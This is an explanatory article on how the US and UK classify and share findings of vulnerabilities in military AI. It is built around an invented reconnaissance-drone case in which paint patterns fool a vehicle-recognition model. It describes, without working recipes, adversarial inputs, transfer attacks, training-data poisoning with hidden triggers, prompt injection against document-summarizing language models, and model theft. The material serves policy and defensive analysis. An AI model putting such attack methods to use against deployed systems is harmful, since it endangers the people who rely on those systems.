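# Classification and disclosure of vulnerabilities in military AI systems

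## Weaknesses in military AI and the rules on who may know of them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in drone video, sort intelligence reports and plan supply, and all such systems have weaknesses. A weakness, or vulnerability, is a property of a system that an opponent can use to make it fail, mislead its users or reveal information. When a tester, a soldier or an outsider finds one in a fielded system (one already in use), an official has to decide who may know about it. The official can classify the finding, share it among people with security clearances, or make it public. Classifying it keeps it from adversaries but also from most other people. Most of the public record on this choice is American. The main American rule on classification dates from 2009 and does not mention AI.

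The following case is invented. An army flies a small reconnaissance drone whose onboard model marks military vehicles in the video and passes their positions to the artillery. The drone's vendor started from a commercial base model, a general-purpose image model that another company trained and sells widely, and trained it further on pictures of vehicles. Two years after the drone entered service, a government test team flies it over a test range. The model marks 46 of 50 plain trucks but only 4 of 50 trucks painted with a certain pattern of pale diagonal bars. Anyone with a stencil could apply the pattern in an afternoon. The team suspects that the fault lies in the base model. A second program (the office and budget line that develops, buys and maintains one military system) uses the same base model in cameras that guard airfields. An allied army has also bought the drone, and a university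 group unaware of the drone is studying the base model.

### How a model's weakness differs from a coding error

A coding error makes a program do something its author did not intend. An engineer can usually find the line, change it and test whether the change worked. The drone's model also runs on code, but its ability to find trucks comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs matched the examples. Nobody wrote a rule for what a truck looks like, so there is no faulty rule to correct.

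The bars on the trucks are an adversarial input, which is an input altered so that a model that otherwise works well gives a wrong answer. The software still runs exactly as its programmers wrote it. Let *f* be the model, *x* a picture and *y* the right answer, so that *f(x) = y*. The attacker looks for a change *δ*, smaller than some limit *ε*, for which *f(x + δ) ≠ y*. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would move the model's score, shift all the pixels in the harmful direction, and repeat. Without the weights, the attacker can try many inputs and watch the answers, or build the pattern on a different model and hope that it carries over (a transfer attack). In the field, an opponent can paint the truck but cannot edit the picture, so the pattern has to work from many angles, at many distances and in poor light, which is harder.

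Poisoned training data produces a similar failure. An attacker adds pictures to the training set that carry a particular mark and a false label, and the model learns to connect the two, so the mark works as a hidden trigger. The model does well on ordinary tests because the trigger is absent, and reviewing the source code does not reveal the flaw because it is in the weights. The poisoning may also have happened earlier, among the pictures the base model's developer collected. The test team in the invented case cannot tell from its range results whether the bars fool the model by accident or because somebody planted them as a trigger. The difference matters for secrecy because, if somebody planted the trigger, at least one outsider already knows of it.

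Language models are also vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text they process. A model that summarizes captured documents receives its operator's orders and the documents in a single stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a document can redirect it, for instance by telling it to leave out every mention of a certain unit. A similar attack on conventional software involves typing a database command into a web form. Programmers addressed that problem by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but language models have no equally firm separation. Developers add filters and train the models to disregard planted instructions, which makes the attack fail more often but does not rule it out.

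An adversary can steal a model by copying its weights file, or by sending it many queries and training an imitation on the answers. The original model keeps working normally, but the adversary can now test attacks on the copy unobserved. A drone built on a commercial base model gives an adversary a head start, since the adversary may be able to buy the base model.

A model can also be unreliable without an opponent's involvement. One trained on summer pictures may miss trucks in snow, and most engineers would call that a performance limit to record in the manual. It becomes a weakness once an opponent learns of the limit and moves when it snows. AI systems also contain ordinary coding errors, in the video decoder, the radio link or the library that loads the model. Much of what is known about disclosing weaknesses comes from such errors and has to be applied to models with care. An attacker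 who reads that a decoder mishandles memory often still needs days of work to exploit the error, but needs almost none to copy the paint pattern from a photograph of a truck that fooled a model. The model may also be much harder to repair than the decoder.

### How the finding becomes classified

President Barack Obama signed the order that governs classification, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, publishes it. The order remains in force; ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, described it as the source of the classification rules in August 2026, in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). It contains nothing specific to AI, so a weakness in a military AI model, such as a failure to detect trucks, comes under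 the same rules as a weakness in a tank's armor.

Under Section 1.1 of the order, information can be classified only if the Government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the Government. The test team's report meets this condition, but the university group's work does not, because the group used its own money and a model anyone can buy. Classification under the order therefore binds people who learned of the flaw through the Government, but not someone who finds the same flaw independently.

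The information must also fall within a category in section 1.4. Paragraph (g) covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures, projects, plans, or protection services" that relate to national security. Because it covers both vulnerabilities and capabilities, an official need not decide whether a model's failure to detect trucks in snow is a vulnerability or just poor performance. A figure for the model's accuracy fits the paragraph in either case. Paragraph (a), on weapons systems and military plans, might also apply.

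Falling within paragraph (g) only makes a weakness eligible. The official must also determine that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The expected harm fixes the level:

- **Confidential:** damage to the national security.
- **Secret:** serious damage.
- **Top Secret:** exceptionally grave damage.

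For the drone, the description would be roughly that an enemy who reads the report paints its trucks, the drone misses them, and troops who relied on the drone come under fire. Whether that is damage or serious damage depends on facts outside the model, such as how many units fly the drone and whether they have a second sensor to check it. For fielded weapons, the resulting classification is often Secret. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the order forbids classification, and if the doubt is about the level, it requires the lower one. Neither rule creates a right that anyone can enforce in court.

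The damage test is looser in practice than it looks. The order's implementing regulation appears in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Classification*, in a version current to 7 August 2026. Under it, the official need not write the damage down when making the decision, but must be able to support the decision in writing if somebody later challenges it or demands access. A weak case for secrecy can therefore stand for years if no one asks to see it.

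Few people may make this kind of decision, which the rules call original classification. Executive Order 13526 gives the power to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials to whom one of these has delegated it in writing. They number in the hundreds across the Department of Defense, according to an Air Force notice described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). A test engineer is almost certainly not among them. If an engineer or contractor finds information that seems to need classification but isn't covered by any guidance, under the order that person must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

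More often, there is already a security classification guide, which lists the facts about a program that are classified and the level of each. The eCFR text requires each guide to name the official responsible, state precisely which elements of information need protection, give the level and a concise reason for each, and set a date or event for declassification. The engineer looks up the entry and copies the marking onto the report. This is called derivative classification, and it requires training but no special authority. So an official probably made the decision about the painted trucks years earlier, by approving a line in the drone's guide that classifies weaknesses in target recognition as Secret. The official did so without knowing about the diagonal bars, the airfield cameras or the ally's purchase.

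Agencies must review their guides at least every five years to check whether the guides still fit "current operational and technical circumstances". In that time, a vendor might replace a recognition model several times. The regulation encourages users to report entries that need changing sooner but does not require them to.

The Pentagon itself is critical of how it classifies information. In a memo of 5 October 2026, which Lawrence reports, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that dysfunctional procedures lead to incorrect classifications and slow innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes". The Air Force notice, issued in August, described outdated documentation, high error rates and frequent over-classification. Both documents argue for a new Air Force system that uses AI to help manage classification decisions, which gave officials a reason to emphasise the old method's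 faults. Neither document singles out reports of weaknesses. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed with the memo about over-classification and stovepipes, but warned that automation could spread wrong markings faster.

### What officials may not hide, and who can object

Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error; to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency; to restrain competition; or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. For example, officials may not classify a report that a fielded drone misses nine in ten painted trucks just to spare the office that bought it embarrassment. The section also forbids classifying basic scientific research unless it clearly relates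 to national security.

These bans depend on the official's reason for classifying. Suppose the program office skipped a test that would have revealed the problem with the bars before the drone entered service. The office may not classify the report to hide the skipped test, but it may classify the report because an enemy could use it, which also hides the skipped test. An outsider sees the same marking in both cases. The honest course is to separate the weakness from the skipped test, and the order partly supports this. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and, whenever practicable, move a small classified part into an addendum so that the rest can circulate more widely.

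Under the order, people with lawful access to the report are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its marking when they believe it is improper. Under the procedure in the eCFR, the challenge must be in writing but can simply ask why the information is classified. The agency may not retaliate against a challenger who acts in good faith. Within 60 days, it must either answer in writing or send an acknowledgment that gives a later date for the answer. After 120 days without a response, the challenger may go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose rulings only the President can overturn. The information stays classified while the challenge is pending.

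ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals awaiting a ruling from that panel in August 2026, over half of them there because an agency had missed a deadline. The count combines challenges from insiders with requests from the public to declassify old records, so it doesn't show how long a dispute over a drone would take. Still, a test engineer who wants staff on the airfield program to learn about the bars this year would do better to find someone there with a clearance.

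Under the eCFR rules, classification is meant to end. The official first looks for a date or event less than ten years away when the information will stop being sensitive. If there is none, the official sets the period at ten years, or at up to 25 if needed. For the drone, a sensible event would be the day the last unit receives a corrected model. A leak does not end the classification. If the university group independently published the pattern, officials would have to consider whether releasing their own report could still do harm. It might, by confirming that a drone in service has the fault.

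### Who may read a classified report

Executive Order 13526 requires anyone reading the report to have a favorable decision on eligibility (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that they require the information for assigned work. The airfield-camera program plainly has a use for the report, but its staff do not know that it exists and cannot ask for it. The drone office knows about the report but may not know that the cameras share the drones' base model. The rule works only if somebody is in a position to match the finding with the people who need it, and in the invented case nobody is.

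The order permits more sharing than its reputation suggests. It directs agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions. One agency may pass another's information to a third without asking, unless the originator has marked the document to require permission. The whole Department of Defense counts as a single agency for this purpose, so the rules on sharing between agencies do not prevent the drone office from sharing with the airfield office. The obstacles are the need-to-know requirement and the habits of the people who apply it. A special access program restricts information further, to its own list of readers. The order allows such a program only when the threat to particular information is exceptional and the normal rules seem insufficient.

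A releasability marking shows which foreign governments, if any, may receive a document. NOFORN bars release to foreign nationals, and REL TO, followed by a list of countries, permits release to those countries. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency pass another agency's classified information to a foreign government if a statute, the order and its directives, or the President allows it, or if the originating agency consents. Buying the same drone therefore does not entitle an ally to the report, even if it fights beside American units, and someone must still decide to release it. In an emergency involving an imminent threat to life or the defense of the homeland, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify. A painted convoy on its way to an allied position might meet that test, but a general worry about such convoys would not.

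### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) sits below the three classification levels. It is government information that is not classified but may go only to certain recipients. In a notice of 2 September, ISOO (2026) cited a separate order, Executive Order 13556, and the program's own regulation as the basis of the CUI program. Recipients do not need a clearance. The holder may share CUI with someone who needs it for a lawful government purpose, unless an added marking further limits who may receive it.

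The National Archives' registry of CUI categories includes *Information Systems Vulnerability Information*, which it describes as information that, without protection, "could result in adverse effects to information systems". The marking is CUI, or CUI//ISVI where an agency wants to show the category, and the legal basis is two sections of federal law on information security. The category is "Basic", meaning that the government's standard CUI controls apply and the underlying law adds none of its own. The registry entry defines an information system as a set of resources organized to collect, process or use information, among other things. A vehicle recognizer easily fits that definition, though it was evidently written for office networks.

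The drone office could keep the link between the bars and the drone Secret and write a separate CUI note stating only that a certain commercial base model overlooks objects with certain markings. The airfield program and the base model's developer could both act on the note. But a reader might combine it with other information and infer that the drone has the same weakness. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that would itself merit classification, and Wallin told Lawrence that an adversary can infer from declassified records what remains secret. The risk is greater if the drone's use of that base model is public knowledge, and vendors like to advertise such uses.

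Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (2026) reports that contractors often struggle to tell what counts as CUI and that requirements vary between programs and agencies. The September notice tells agencies to explain to prime contractors which government-supplied information is CUI, how to identify CUI that the contractor produces, and how to dispute a marking. CUI can also carry markings that govern its release. The National Archives reports that in October 2021 it added one of these, RELIDO, which lets a designated disclosure official decide whether to release the information to foreigners.

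The CUI marking also does not determine what the public may obtain. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for authority to withhold CUI from disclosure under public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). The request suggests that the marking does not already give it that power. Transparency advocates objected that the change could sharply reduce scrutiny of the largest federal agency.

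### Coordinated disclosure, and the people in dispute

Coordinated disclosure, a way of handling weaknesses in civilian software, developed largely outside government. The finder tells the vendor privately first and the public later, usually once a fix exists. The vendor reproduces the fault, judges how serious it is and prepares a patch. The two sides agree on a date, commonly about 90 days away, when the vendor releases the patch with a short notice and the finder may publish the details. If several vendors use the same faulty component, a neutral coordinator may bring them in together so that one vendor's patch does not expose the others' customers. The deadline gives the finder leverage because the details will come out even if the vendor does nothing.

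The government has recently moved toward part of this model. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find and validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. The order concerns software flaws, and it is an open question whether that term covers a pattern of paint that misleads a model.

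Coordinated disclosure fits the drone case poorly in several ways. Government testers are not free to publish when a deadline passes, so the deadline puts no pressure on the vendor. Fixing the flaw may require a newly trained model and fresh trials instead of a patch, and units in the field may keep flying the old version for months. Their own government may also want to keep the flaw for use against others who rely on the same base model. The United States has a formal equities process for making that choice. Coordinated disclosure has a record in conventional software, but for models inside weapons it is so far mostly a proposal.

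The argument over who should know concerns several audiences. Vendors come first because they can change the product, and the drone has two. The company that built the drone works for the military and probably employs people with clearances. The company that trained the base model sells mainly to civilians and may employ very few people with clearances, but it could correct the fault for every customer. Other programs, such as the airfield cameras, may have the same flaw. They can at least add a mitigation, such as a second sensor or a limit on use, which lowers the risk without removing the weakness. Allies who fly the drone face the same painted trucks, but each allied government that receives the report is another place it could leak from.

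Researchers and the public are the widest audience and the most contested. The university group might explain why the bars work and find a remedy that the vendors missed. Voters and legislators have an interest in knowing whether the weapons they pay for perform as promised. But any report released to these groups is available to the adversary on the same day.

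## The case for classifying weaknesses

Officials who favor classification are mainly concerned with keeping adversaries from learning about weaknesses, and in 2018 the US Department of Defense tended to classify them. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says officials reported that the department had no common guidance on classifying cyber weaknesses in its weapons. Air Force guidance and the officials' accounts indicated that weaknesses in fielded systems were typically classified at least Top Secret, one level above the Secret marking in the invented drone's guide. Some were also handled as Sensitive Compartmented Information, which adds controls for material about intelligence sources and methods.

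GAO found that this practice had drawbacks. For example, officials who assessed weaknesses across many weapons could not tell other programs what they had learned. GAO concluded that the department had still chosen protection over sharing, "perhaps because the stakes are so high", though it was guessing at the department's reason. It found the worry about sharing reasonable, because an adversary that understands a weapon better has more ways to attack it, and spies had been stealing information from defense contractors for decades.

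This evidence concerns conventional software, with faults such as badly managed passwords and unencrypted radio links. The nine program offices that GAO interviewed were not a representative sample, and the department was rewriting its cybersecurity policies at the time, so practice may have changed since. Applying the finding to AI is an inference, but some of the reasons for secrecy are stronger for a recognition model than for a password, which an administrator can change in minutes.

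### What an adversary gains from the details

Secrecy is most valuable when a flaw will take a long time to fix, as is often the case with AI. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives several reasons why a vendor may leave a known flaw in a machine-learning model unfixed. A complete fix may not exist, retraining may cost too much, and the retrained model may do its ordinary job worse. In a competition to harden image classifiers, the winning entry trained on more than a billion additional images. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. A defense can also create another weakness. For example, one that stops an enemy from hiding a tank may make it easier to fake tanks that aren't there. These results are more than four years old, and newer defenses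 may do better. Still, if the drone's failure to detect painted trucks can't be fixed for two years, publishing the pattern gives enemies two years to exploit it, while the drone's crews gain only a warning that their commanders could have passed on privately.

The flaw is also in every drone of that type, because each carries the same weights. Every tank of a given type may likewise have the same thin armor plate, but a gunner has to hit that plate, whereas the paint works on any drone that flies past. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends beyond one program. Lohn and Hoffman point out that users often tailor a base model to their own needs, and a flaw in one tailored copy may be missing from another. The airfield cameras may therefore detect the painted trucks. If they don't, the shared flaw is a reason to give the airfield program the report, because it urgently needs the information.

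Defenders also complain that they must guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one. *Attackers, Disclosure and Expectations*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes how an attacker also picks the time, place and method, and doesn't need a change-management committee's approval. Officials conclude that they shouldn't reveal any weakness that an attacker would otherwise have to find. But the same premise weakens their case, because hiding one weakness does little if a system has many and an adversary needs only one. GAO thought the department probably knew about only a fraction of the weaknesses.

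When a recognition model uses camera images, its operator can have the advantage over an attacker. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a mobile missile launcher painted to evade such a model, which a single frame from one badly shaded angle may reveal. Most published attacks on machine learning are similarly fragile. Researchers show that an attack is possible in a laboratory, but they assume access and conditions that a real attacker would have to arrange.

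That fragility is the best reason to protect a test report. An enemy can find dozens of candidate patterns in the research literature but can't tell which of them would fool this drone, in this light, from this height. The test team's report shows that the diagonal bars do. Without it, the enemy would need its own test program, which it probably couldn't run because it has neither the drone nor a range to fly it over. Lohn and Hoffman recommend that disclosures of AI flaws include working attacks, because security teams need them to check their own tailored models. They consider this fairly safe because such attacks seldom work in practice, but that reasoning applies to laboratory patterns, not to one that a military test team has already proved on the range.

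Small findings can also reveal more when combined. Suppose one unclassified note mentions that a drone's recognition model does poorly in snow, another that it fails when the camera looks down too steeply, and a third that crews switch to a heat sensor at dusk. A patient reader could work out how high the drone flies, in which months it is least useful and which units rely on it. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010), a study of secrecy in counterterrorism, cites the case of Sean Gorman, a doctoral student who in 2003 used public information to map the fiber-optic network of the United States and identified its choke points. Shapiro and Siegel add that his map also implied cost-effective ways to make the network more robust, so the danger of combination doesn't by itself settle whether to release the pieces. Officials still have difficulty ruling out that danger, because nobody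 can list in advance all the documents that a new one might be combined with.

### Britain's equities process and software that is "vulnerable by design"

The United Kingdom has published a procedure for deciding when to keep quiet about flaws that GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, knows of in technology generally, including products that millions of civilians use. GCHQ may want to keep such a flaw secret so that it can use it to spy, but the procedure also gives reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to spying.

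GCHQ and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), announced the procedure in November 2018 (GCHQ and NCSC, 2018). It starts from the presumption that telling the vendor about a flaw serves the national interest. According to *The Equities Process*, by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), overcoming that presumption requires "a clear and overriding national security benefit" in keeping the flaw secret. IPCO oversees the procedure and has done so on a statutory basis since December 2022.

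A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence considers each flaw first. Bailiwick Express' *GCHQ reveals process behind shielding software flaws* explains what follows if the panel can't agree. The case goes to a board that includes other government departments, then to the NCSC's chief executive and, in rare cases, as far as the foreign secretary. Officials keep a decision to retain a flaw under review and may leave it for a year at most. The criteria, which Tech Monitor printed at length, fall under three heads:

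- **Remediation:** whether there is a workable way to reduce the flaw's impact, and whether releasing it would itself harm national security.
- **Operational necessity:** what intelligence the flaw yields and how far the agencies depend on it.
- **Defensive risk:** how likely someone else is to find or exploit it, what damage would follow, and whether users could protect themselves without a patch.

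Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that British and American agencies by default disclose over 90 percent of the flaws they find. Outsiders had little means of checking this. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* noted in 2018 that GCHQ had no duty to report to the public.

Some of the British reasons for secrecy depend only on the product. According to Bailiwick Express, they apply when the flaw cannot be fixed, the vendor no longer supports the product, or the design is so poor that the product can never be secure. GCHQ calls the last group "vulnerable-by-design", and Lohn and Hoffman quote its reasoning that "there is no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software".

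On that reasoning, an official could call almost any image or language model inherently vulnerable and never disclose a flaw in it, because nobody has a complete defense against adversarial inputs or planted instructions. Lohn and Hoffman warned that this could leave users of a wide range of systems unaware of their risks. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, written for a group of technology companies, praised the British government for promising not to publicize flaws before solutions exist. Under that promise, the public might never learn of a flaw that has no solution.

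However, disclosure also lets users mitigate a flaw they can't repair, a benefit this reasoning leaves out. GCHQ's own criteria cover such measures. A particular flaw may also be repairable even if the whole class isn't. More training on pictures of trucks with diagonal bars might make the drone resistant to that pattern but not to others, which would still be useful if enemies know only that one. The exemption therefore gives some support to withholding a hard-to-fix flaw from the public, but very little to withholding it from the people who fly the drone.

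Case-by-case decisions can also hide growing overall risk. In the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, IPCO approved of GCHQ's care over individual flaws but questioned how far it assessed the combined risk of all its decisions over time. If a military classified each fault in its AI models separately, even for sound reasons, many units could end up relying on one base model whose full record of faults no office had read.

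### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, but a wartime poster read "loose lips sink ships". In 2004 Peter Swire, an American law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy and computer security, asked when each is right. His answer, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranked these effects as high or low, without numbers.

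| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

In the open-source case, publication gives attackers little help because they can study the software anyway. It improves the defense because outside experts find mistakes and many separate users learn how to protect themselves. In the public-domain case, the facts make little difference to either side. Information sharing is harder because the same facts help both attackers and many defenders, so the defenders want to share them only with one another.

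Swire treated military secrecy as a separate case because of how armies are organized. An army knows who its own people are and can inform them without informing the enemy. Its chain of command can also order a defense to be put in place, so it doesn't need publicity to spread the fix or public pressure to get it made. Under those conditions, disclosure helps attackers and adds almost nothing for defenders.

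The value of secrecy also depends on how often an attacker can try. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) described a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but the next one has heard about it and walks around it. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program thousands of times and share what they learn, so its secrets don't last. Swire observed that a hidden camera is different because a trespasser can pass it many times without learning that it is there.

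Swire was writing about conventional computers, but the distinction applies fairly well to the drone. An enemy driver with bars on his truck can't see whether the model marked it. He may notice that no shells arrived, but there are many reasons artillery might not fire. He learns little from each trip past the drone, so a secret about its performance could last. The commercial base model is closer to the firewall, since an adversary who buys a copy can probe it freely, and its flaws will not stay secret as long. Swire's reasoning therefore strongly supports hiding the link between the bars and the drone, but offers weaker support for hiding the flaw in the base model.

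Swire's military case also assumes that the hierarchy will get the warning to every defender who needs it. GAO's account suggests that in 2018 the Pentagon's hierarchy often did not, and when warnings don't reach defenders, the problem belongs under information sharing. Swire also doubted officials' judgment about secrecy, arguing in the 2001 draft that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to keep more secret about computer security than is good for society.

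### A break-even calculation

Swire's high and low rankings can be replaced with numbers. The following calculation is an illustration only. It comes from no published source, and its inputs are invented. It compares keeping a finding inside one program with sharing it among a wider cleared circle, using four quantities:

- *p* is the chance in a year that an adversary learns of the flaw if the program tells nobody.
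- *q* is the added chance that it learns through the wider circle, by a leak or a theft.
- *s* is the share of the risk that the program removes by itself.
- *r* is the share removed once others know and can help.

If the program keeps the finding to itself, the remaining risk is *p(1 − s)*. If it shares, the adversary can learn of the flaw in either of two ways. Adding *p* and *q* would count twice the cases in which both happen, so the chance is *p + q − pq*, assuming that the two are independent. Sharing leaves less risk when

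*(p + q − pq)(1 − r) < p(1 − s)*.

Take *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.10. Secrecy leaves a risk of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Sharing raises the adversary's chance to 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.145. For the two to come out equal, 1 − *r* must be 0.09 / 0.145, or about 0.62. Sharing therefore has to remove about 38 percent of the risk to break even, against the 10 percent that the program would have removed alone. The threshold moves a good deal with the inputs:

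| *p* | *q* | *s* | Share of risk that sharing must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 74% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 66% |

The case for classifying is strongest in the second row, where the adversary is very unlikely to find the flaw unaided and most of the danger comes from leaks by the circle. It is also strong in the last row, where a capable program can halve the risk without help. It is weak where the adversary will probably find the flaw anyway or where the circle leaks very little. As *q* approaches zero, the threshold falls to *s*, so sharing only has to reduce the risk by more than the program would have alone. Publication is the opposite extreme. If the adversary is certain to read the report, and *p* and *s* are as in the first row, disclosure must remove 91 percent of the risk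 to break even.

The calculation covers a single year, which makes secrecy look better than it would over a longer period. At *p* = 0.10 a year, the adversary has about a 41 percent chance of finding the flaw unaided within five years. If the wider circle adds its 5 percent only once, soon after the report goes out, the threshold over five years drops from 38 to about 16 percent. If the circle adds 5 percent every year, the threshold drops only to about 32 percent. Either way, the claim that AI weaknesses stay open for years supports classification less than its proponents suppose, because the adversary has those same years to search. However, the formula overstates the benefit of sharing, because it counts the full benefit from the first day even though repairs take time.

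The largest omission is the gain to other programs. Suppose the airfield cameras have the same flaw, exploiting it would do as much harm there as on the drone, and the airfield staff do nothing about it because nobody has told them. Secrecy then leaves a risk of 0.09 for the drone and 0.10 for the cameras, or 0.19 in all. Now suppose the drone program shares the report and gets no help in return. It still removes only 10 percent of its own risk, but the airfield staff add a second sensor that removes 80 percent of theirs. The total is 0.145 × 0.90 + 0.145 × 0.20, or about 0.16. Sharing reduces the combined risk, even though it raises the drone's from 0.09 to 0.13. An official responsible only for the drone would still classify the report and tell nobody outside the program.

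## The case for sharing among cleared people, and the lessons programs lose

Supporters of sharing among cleared people want the official who holds the drone's test report to decide as if also responsible for the airfield cameras. They would give the finding to every cleared person who designs, connects to, operates or defends an affected system. For the drone, that means the vendor's engineers, the artillery staff whose computers receive the truck positions, the crews, and the specialists who would respond if an enemy attacked the drone. Supporters do not ask for publication, because they agree that adversaries should not learn of a weakness.

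The kind of secrecy Swire defended works only if the warning reaches those people. In its 2018 report on weapon cybersecurity, GAO described how such warnings fail to reach them.

### How GAO gathered its evidence

GAO conducted the audit from July 2017 to October 2018 and focused on weapons still in development. Its staff read reports of cybersecurity tests that the department ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. They chose at least one program from each service and several kinds of system, such as aircraft, ships and communications. They interviewed officials in nine major program offices, chosen to cover every service and to include weapons with many links to other weapons. They also spoke to all the military test organizations, the National Security Agency (NSA), and six outside bodies with cybersecurity expertise, including the RAND Corporation, the MITRE Corporation and Sandia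 National Laboratory.

To publish an unclassified report, GAO withheld the programs' names and kept some examples vague, so readers can't check which programs had trouble or how often. But in interviews, officials from most of the organizations, including NSA, which takes secrecy seriously, acknowledged difficulty sharing information within the department. All of this evidence concerns conventional cyber weaknesses.

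### Five people who did not get the report

Department officials gave GAO five examples of the difficulty, and each has a counterpart in the drone case.

Officials from one heavily connected weapon program said their system was only as secure as its weakest link, but classification prevented them from learning the weaknesses of the systems it was linked to. The artillery's computer has the same problem. It gets truck locations from the drone, and if no trucks appear on the screen, its operators may assume the road is empty.

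Program officials would not receive the details of a cyber attack on their own weapon, because of how intelligence agencies classify such information. If an agency learned that an enemy convoy had slipped past the drone by painting bars on its trucks, the drone's engineers might hear only that something had gone wrong. They would then have no way to learn that an adversary already knew about the bars.

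The Office of the Secretary of Defense had staff who assessed the cyber weaknesses of weapons and planned how to reduce the risk. Congress had ordered this work in 2015, requiring the department to evaluate every weapon system by the end of 2019, so these staff were among the few people who could see weaknesses across programs. But they were not allowed to tell other programs what they learned about specific weaknesses. They planned to pass lessons to the test organizations and the department's chief information officer. It seems that they could share general lessons with those offices but could not tell the airfield program that its cameras probably had a problem.

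Some operators, including people whose job was to defend the systems, lacked the clearance to read about threats and weaknesses. Some Navy ships had no facilities for receiving or storing highly classified information, so even sailors with the right clearance could not read the reports on board. A drone crew at a small forward base could face either problem. A new rule could let the assessors talk to people in other programs, but ships without secure facilities would still be unable to receive the reports.

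### Why old flaws turn up in new designs

Some of the outside experts told GAO that flawed designs can appear in new systems when designers do not know that those designs caused weaknesses elsewhere. Suppose that testers find a way to take over a missile's maintenance port, and the program classifies the finding. Three years later another contractor, building a radar and unaware of the finding, chooses the same port for the same sensible reasons. The department then has the same flaw in two systems, although nobody was careless.

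The experts described how this can happen, but GAO does not say how often it did. Secrecy probably does not explain all of the repetition, since engineers can learn that passwords should be strong without reading a classified report. Secrecy matters more for faults that are hard to foresee, such as a recognition model's vulnerability to a particular paint pattern.

Test findings are also scarce, which makes each one worth passing on. One test team had 41 hours with a system. Officials said most cybersecurity assessments took a few days to a few weeks, but they thought a determined adversary could spend months or years. Testers in a hurry look for the easiest way in and leave the rest unexamined. If ten programs share a component, a finding from one program's test could save the other nine from repeating the search.

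However, people who hear about a weakness may not believe it. Some program officials dismissed test results on their own systems as unrealistic, arguing that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organizations and NSA officials disagreed, saying that real adversaries do not face a tester's limits on time and money. A manager who can dismiss a test of his own weapon will find it even easier to dismiss a test of someone else's. GAO made no recommendations in 2018 and said it was difficult to balance protecting information with sharing it.

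### What later audits found

A 2021 follow-up study by GAO of five programs found better access to expertise and more cybersecurity testing during development than in the past, although three of the five programs' contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them. GAO left out classified sources because of the pandemic, and those sources are where evidence of how classified findings were shared would be. The improvement in testing therefore doesn't show that sharing improved. More tests produce more findings, so if the barriers of 2018 were still in place, more people were missing them.

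In July 2026 the department's inspector general, DoW OIG (2026), reviewed 12 of its own reports from March 2019 to May 2026. (The initials reflect the department's newer name, the Department of War.) The reports repeatedly found that parts of the department did not consistently scan their networks for weaknesses, reduce the ones they found, or install updates on time. These were ordinary computer networks, not AI models, and a lack of sharing can hardly be the main cause, because network administrators already know that they should install updates. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, an earlier audit by the same office found that the department had not consistently mitigated weaknesses that its own red teams (staff who attack a system to test it) had reported, partly because it had not assessed how those weaknesses affected its missions. Sharing can keep programs from repeating flaws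 out of ignorance, but these audits suggest that repeated flaws also have other causes.

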